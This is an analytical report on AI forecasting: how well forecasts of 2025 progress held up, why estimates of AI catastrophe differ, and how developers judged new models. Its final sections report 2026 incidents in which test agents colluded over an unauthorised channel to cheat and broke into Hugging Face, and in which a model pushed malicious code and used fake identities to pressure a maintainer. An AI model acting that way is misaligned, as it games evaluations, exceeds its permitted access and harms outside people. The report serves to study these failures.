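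Some forecasts for 2025 were accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through an AI newsletter or posts on X. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a computer-use test (60% against 72.6%) and a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

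The same group was well calibrated on these technical questions. Many respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about 81% of the ranges for the survey's five benchmarks did. Only 58% of their ranges for the revenue of three AI companies contained the answer. They expected $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

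By contrast, forecasts of AI's wider effects have tended to be accurate or too high. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP and employment by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier tournament with cash prizes also underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. People who underestimate AI's test performance may therefore still overestimate how quickly it will change society.

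### Curves, trends and baselines

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while a test is too hard for almost every model, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near 100%. If the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% reaches about 4% after one doubling, 25% after four, 72% after seven and 95% after ten.

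| Doublings of the odds | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% |

At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but people can easily read it as a gain of two points and expect two more. Todd admits to having made this mistake. Near the top of the curve, people can instead expect too much progress. Some respondents in the 2025 survey expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly to around 90%, as scores often do once they start to rise, but they reached only 81% that year.

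The S-shape doesn't fully explain the errors on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3, the leading model at the start of 2025, scored about 19%, and the best model at the end of the year scored 41%. Even a straight line through those two scores reaches 75% by the middle of 2027. LEAP's experts answered before seeing the second score, but their forecast of 75% for 2030 suggests that many expected progress to slow. Progress sped up instead. The odds of solving a problem tripled during 2025 and then rose about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026, which no curve fitted to the 2025 scores would have predicted.

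Forecasters also had to choose between trends, because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. If a quantity used to double every year and now doubles every six months, it would grow fourfold over two years on the old trend and sixteenfold on the new one. A forecast of eightfold growth would be off by a factor of two in either case. Compromising in this way is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had returned to its former pace.

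Some errors came partly from inaccurate starting figures. The 2025 survey gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, part of which was four months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result but still much too low, because the companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold. LEAP had a similar problem when it asked about the share of working hours that involve AI. It told panellists that the current share was 2%, but the researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

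### Inexperience, doctrine and incentives in these forecasts

Superforecasters did worse on AI in the 2022 tournament than domain experts did, and their experience may be part of the reason. They practice mostly on political questions, where the safest answer is often that little will change by the deadline. Expecting little change helped them on many of the tournament's other questions, about unlikely events that did not happen, but it made their AI forecasts worse because AI was improving fast. The Western analysts who judged Russia's army by its war in Syria also relied on experience from different conditions.

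If forecasters went wrong because they lacked feedback, their forecasts should improve as results come in, and to some extent they have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect eight-hour time horizons two years sooner than the experts do. Todd reports better results after correcting the errors about curves and trends.

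Early in 2026, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, in 2028. Good Judgment, the company that employs many of them, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the published summary of that survey had lost the nuance of the full report. By July, several models were statistically level with superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Because the models had only matched superforecasters, the 2028 forecast may still prove right, but it already looks too late.

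*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier predicted dates in surveys of AI researchers, although it warns that the wording of questions and the choice of respondents affect such results. If forecasters can foresee the direction of their next revision, they should revise their forecasts now. A long run of revisions in the same direction is therefore better evidence of directional bias than a single large miss, though a long, unforeseeable acceleration in AI progress would produce the same pattern.

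Doctrine is only a loose comparison, because the panellists belong to no single organisation. The closest parallel is the belief that current AI recombines patterns it has learned and would need an entirely new design to produce original mathematics. A mathematician on the panel wrote that such systems seemed unable to do creative work at all. People who were sure of this could dismiss rising test scores as irrelevant. Relying on past cases, which is normally good practice, also misled forecasters. Human mathematicians had produced one solution in 25 years, but their record was a poor basis for predicting what a new kind of solver would do.

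There is little sign that incentives explain the low forecasts. Staff of AI companies have a financial reason to expect rapid progress, yet Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of people in industry, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. The 2022 tournament rewarded good forecasting, but its participants still underestimated progress. Company leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate and probably did to some extent, but they were more accurate about recent progress than most of the people who discounted their claims. Discounting those claims was still reasonable in 2025, because nobody could yet tell which came from inside knowledge and which from salesmanship.

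Much of the recent error can be explained without these causes. Old baselines, misread curves and doubt about whether a fast trend will last are ordinary problems of extrapolation, and they can cause errors in either direction. Forecasters who respond to what happened in 2026 by always projecting the fastest recent trend will do well while that trend continues, but if it slows they will overestimate progress, as Simon did.

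## Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe and why experts disagree

People who underestimated AI's progress may have underestimated its dangers too, but forecasts of danger are much harder to score. Most of them run to 2050 or 2100, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Informed people also disagree widely. In 2023, two small groups studied the question together for eight weeks. At the end, one group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 was 0.12%, and the other's was 20%.

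### The main estimates

The best-known figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that the organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, they asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The table gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 domain experts in AI.

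| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. The two groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, and nearly agree about how bad it would be. As a rough calculation, dividing each group's median extinction estimate for 2100 by its median catastrophe estimate implies that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and 25% according to the experts.

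The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074%).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures, and 38% of the researchers gave at least 10%. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

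The researchers and the tournament experts were answering different questions, though their estimates of 5% and 3% are similar. The researchers estimated the risk over an unlimited period, assumed that very capable AI would arrive, and could count outcomes in which people survived.

More recent surveys have asked about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the institute's LEAP panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

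In June, the University of Queensland (2026) published another expert panel's assessment of 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risks. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in five years would be over 85%, which is higher than the LEAP panel's figure for a mostly milder event over nearly 25 years. But the risks probably overlap a great deal, since one disaster could count under several headings, and the LEAP forecasters did not have to assume that nobody would act. A newspaper could cite either this panel or the 2022 tournament and truthfully report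 that experts see a 10% chance of "AI catastrophe", although the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

### How the wording changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers changed greatly with how the question was asked. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers gave the same people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the chance in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

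The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also tested members of the public, who had probably never thought about the number before. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar but probably weaker effect might apply to the researchers they surveyed, because researchers have more training with numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Nobody has yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters in a comparable test. If it lowered the experts' 3% by even a factor of 100, the result would be 0.03%.

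Experts' answers also change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to answer one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
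| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely to do so than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate was twice as high for the narrower question, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to picture. The same thing had happened in the 2022 survey. The researchers were no more consistent about dates. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

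Giving forecasters a list of possible outcomes can also affect their answers. Zucker reports in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that 269 forecasters on the website Metaculus divided 100% among five futures for AI by 2050 and gave 12% to the one in which AI causes human extinction. That is 400 times the 0.03% that the tournament superforecasters gave for the same year. Someone who has to divide 100% among five options may hesitate to give any of them so little. The Metaculus forecasters may also have been more worried to begin with, and none of them could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

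*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by the tournament's organisers, describes a general instability in how people treat very small probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked about it. An official who is never asked may therefore ignore a danger that they would overestimate in a survey.

The tournament's two groups answered identical questions after months of discussion, so wording is less likely to explain the gap between their estimates. The ratio between the estimates is therefore more informative than either number alone.

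### Are superforecasters too slow to expect the unprecedented?

Superforecasters tend to expect little change. This habit hurt their forecasts of AI progress and may also lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Zucker argues that people expect little change even when they have no useful precedent, and wait for proof that something is happening. At the end of January 2020, for instance, the news site Vox tweeted that the new coronavirus would not become a deadly pandemic.

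Incentives may have made this worse. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, wrote in early February that it was too soon to reassure people. Piper later admitted telling family members at the time to plan for quarantine, while softening the published articles to avoid sounding alarmist or getting ahead of health officials. The evidence for this is Piper's own recollection from late March, when the pandemic had already arrived. Zucker chose the example because it ended badly, and concedes that most predicted catastrophes never happen.

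Superforecasters do not give low estimates for every unprecedented event, as they would if they simply refused to believe in such events. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, yet superforecasters thought there was a 4% chance that they would by 2100. In 2026, superforecasters also gave a higher chance than the experts did of an AI-driven disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

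Sceptics most doubt that serious harm from AI would lead to the death of a large part of humanity. Hadshar lists the arguments participants gave for low estimates. Killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and AI would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to reach millions of people in remote places. Humans would defend themselves, and AI might improve security as well as weaken it. Governments would regulate dangerous systems or keep AI away from critical infrastructure. Participants arguing for higher estimates said that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it could use biological or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once. They also expected businesses to give AI control of critical systems for efficiency. These disagreements are about how the world works, and a forecaster could hold either view without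 being generally reluctant to expect change.

### Do specialists select themselves for worry?

People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so a panel of such specialists would give high estimates even if the evidence were weak. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is one of the movement's main concerns. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out before the tournament ended, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual even among specialists.

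In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this explanation to AI researchers in general. Many of them chose the field because they believed AI could change the world, and a person who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be bad. Narayanan and Kapoor add that giving a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

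The survey of AI researchers partly tests this explanation, because the organisers invited people based on their publications, regardless of their views on risk. The median estimate was still 5%, but only 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This fits both sides' accounts, because the arguments may have convinced them, or they may have considered the arguments because they were already worried. Self-selection probably raised the tournament experts' estimates, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and the superforecasters.

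Some of the tournament's results seem to favour the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, but that figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters did better on this measure because they predicted other superforecasters well, and many of them know one another and have discussed forecasts for years. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well.

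Neither superforecasters nor specialists in AI risk get useful feedback on their estimates of existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Superforecasters get plenty of feedback on other kinds of question. Specialists in AI risk can watch systems misbehave in tests, but this doesn't tell them how often such behaviour leads to disaster. The lack of feedback is a good reason to doubt both groups' estimates, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

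### What structured debate changed

The tournament encouraged the two groups to persuade each other and paid for good arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. They had argued through written comments, often with anonymous teammates who took more than a week to reply, and one wished they had held calls to examine their assumptions.

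The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

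The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the debate had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle to agreement.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without one. But the participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned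 participant. The organisers note that this is partly unavoidable, because people would probably not disagree so much if one question could settle the disagreement.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed greatly about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many sceptics found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

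The two groups disagreed because they chose different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid death of everyone is unlikely. The concerned group started from the effect humans have had on less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both precedents are real, but humans have never faced a more intelligent machine, so the data can't show how closely such a contest would resemble either one.

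### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines an estimate of how likely it is that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by a certain date with an estimate of how likely such an AI is to cause a catastrophe. Faster progress than expected is evidence that the first estimate was too low, but it is little evidence of whether the second was.

After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters had been completely wrong about when AGI would arrive, correcting that error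 would have more than quadrupled their estimate, but it would still have been half the experts' original figure and a sixth of their revised one.

The 2023 debate led to a similar conclusion. Both groups expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Yet their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. Progress on many commonly discussed AI capabilities would not have greatly changed either group's estimate.

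By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. In its June update on timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it being before 2039 and a 25% chance of it being after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

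Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than experts had, but they were more optimistic about its effects. About 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Someone who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected may therefore conclude mainly that its benefits will come sooner.

The most direct test compares each person's accuracy with their estimate of risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions it could score, and compared the groups' estimates of various dangers by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In a separate sample of the general public, the more accurate forecasters tended to give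 lower estimates of risk, but that sample was much less accurate overall than the tournament's participants.

These results weaken the argument that the experts must be right about risk because they were less wrong about AI progress. They equally weaken the argument that superforecasters must be right because of their track records. The test is limited, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The organisers will have a better test in 2030, when they can score more questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

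People who worry about AI can forecast its progress well. Three-quarters of the respondents in Epoch AI's survey about 2025 saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and as a group they were well calibrated on that year's technical tests. Their fears evidently hadn't distorted their short-run view of the technology, but a year of test scores can't settle whether those fears are justified.

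### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, owes those people an explanation that reasonable critics could accept. A probability alone is not enough, so the forecaster must be able to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the ways of justifying a probability works for AI catastrophe.

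Insurers base their estimates of accident risk on past accidents among similar drivers, but no comparable cases exist for human extinction by AI. Past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A sound theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to larger ones. No such theory covers technical progress and how governments will respond to it.

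That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation rather than special knowledge or models. A forecaster can allow for model uncertainty, but the size of that allowance is also a guess.

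Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be good enough to justify trusting someone's guesses about the chance of an AI catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Because such small probabilities make up little of either record, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using Brier scores, that the first forecaster was better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it would take about a hundred million.

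They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because of the scoring. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. This incentive is probably weak for extinction, since nobody would survive to impose the penalty, and the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts instead.

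Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials will multiply a guessed 1% chance of catastrophe by billions of lives and conclude that almost any restriction is worthwhile. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own estimate of 15% techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

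One reader replied in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof.

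That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't make the probability low. The problem with track records also applies to low estimates. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million when it is actually one in a thousand could go a whole career without being proved wrong.

A government that refuses to estimate the chance of a disaster still makes an implicit judgment about it when deciding whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that believes the precaution would work and still declines it is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Not knowing the probability doesn't justify declining, though other reasons might, such as concern for liberty or doubt about the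 cost figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they object to the false precision of the published figures. A median of 0.38% looks like a measurement, but rewording the question might change it a lot. Their objection matters most for very costly measures such as halting AI development, where the right choice depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. It matters less for cheaper measures. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

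## AI developers and governments judging the danger of new systems

AI companies publish their own assessments of how dangerous a new model is, usually when they release it. These assessments can be compared with two incidents in July 2026, neither of them a catastrophe. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An Anthropic model that the British government was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody appears to have published a probability for either incident beforehand, so any underestimate can't be measured numerically. The companies did publish ratings and descriptions, which turned out to be partly right.

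### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety document, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

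OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated three new models High but not Critical. Sol, the strongest, had spent days searching widely used software for flaws and found some promising ones, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol and a smaller model "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The company had cautioned when it first announced the models that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

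The system card also included a forecast of misbehaviour. OpenAI took records of its own staff using AI coding agents, had the old and new models each continue from the same points, and graded their actions from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI predicted that the new model, Sol, would take such actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. Grade 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had seen only in artificial tests of the grading system.

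Outside testers had noticed worrying signs. METR caught Sol cheating so often that METR did not trust its own measurement of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for its predecessor. Sol also tried to cheat in 12% of samples from AISI's cybersecurity tests. During one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

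### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that would attack Hugging Face were already communicating when OpenAI published the card. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the agents' records. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and intended them to work separately. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

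The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, so that they could make cheated answers pass as genuine. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

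According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

It is hard to say how wrong OpenAI's assessment was, because an unreleased research model did most of the work and Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI does not appear to have published any assessment of the research model before the attack, so there is no public forecast to compare with the result. Sol's rating could even have been correct, since Sol had help from a more capable model and the agents could achieve far more by pooling their discoveries than any of them could alone.

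But OpenAI concluded in its technical account that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the definition of Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, both said the research model seemed to have met that definition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. Hugging Face was arguably not a fully hardened target, because the agents started with passwords that people had accidentally left on the public internet. But the agents then found previously unknown flaws in its systems, and nobody had told them to attack it.

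OpenAI's forecast of misbehaviour correctly described Sol as more persistent than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. It did not suggest that hundreds of agents would divide up an attack among themselves, which seems to fit the description of grade 4. However, the forecast was about coding work for OpenAI's staff, and it might have been accurate there.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

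The company's later accounts describe several occasions when staff saw part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
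| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a server in the research network | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the research network | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in on 20 July |

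OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, though they are easier to interpret now than they were in June. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so the responders may have taken aggressive behaviour as evidence that the test was working. But by 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and the decision to continue suggests that they did not think this could lead to an attack on another company.

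Inexperience is part of the explanation. OpenAI wrote that its controls had reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", and it calls the attack the first known case of its kind. But its researchers had spent a decade studying AI systems that cheat on their tasks, and its own agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies. The scale and the cooperation were new.

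### The British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had set seven models the task of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Agents took unauthorised action in ten of the 122 runs. The report counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

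In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it normally did.

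Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere. The test conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Errors in some task descriptions also made the challenge look impossible, although the model broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to complete the task.

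AISI admitted that the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. It does not appear to have published a forecast beforehand, so this admission is the only evidence of what it expected. The software developer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters, but he wrote this after the event.

Anthropic had given a general warning. In April 2026, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, it described an earlier Mythos model as its best-aligned to date but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later traced its models' July incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness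 to do harm in order to finish a narrow task, two weaknesses the company had described in earlier system cards. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of behaviour, but we can't tell from this how likely it thought an attack on a real person was.

The October reports raised doubts about the comforting explanation that the model had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated conditions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows it thinks the test is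 a simulation. Evaluators who discount such behaviour will tend to underestimate the danger.

The incident changed how AISI judges the risk of giving models open internet access. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models because realistic tests needed the access, and by its own account it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Successful flights had reassured shuttle managers in a similar way. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Experience improved the institute's judgment in this case, and the incident did little harm because a volunteer was paying attention.

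### What the thresholds left out

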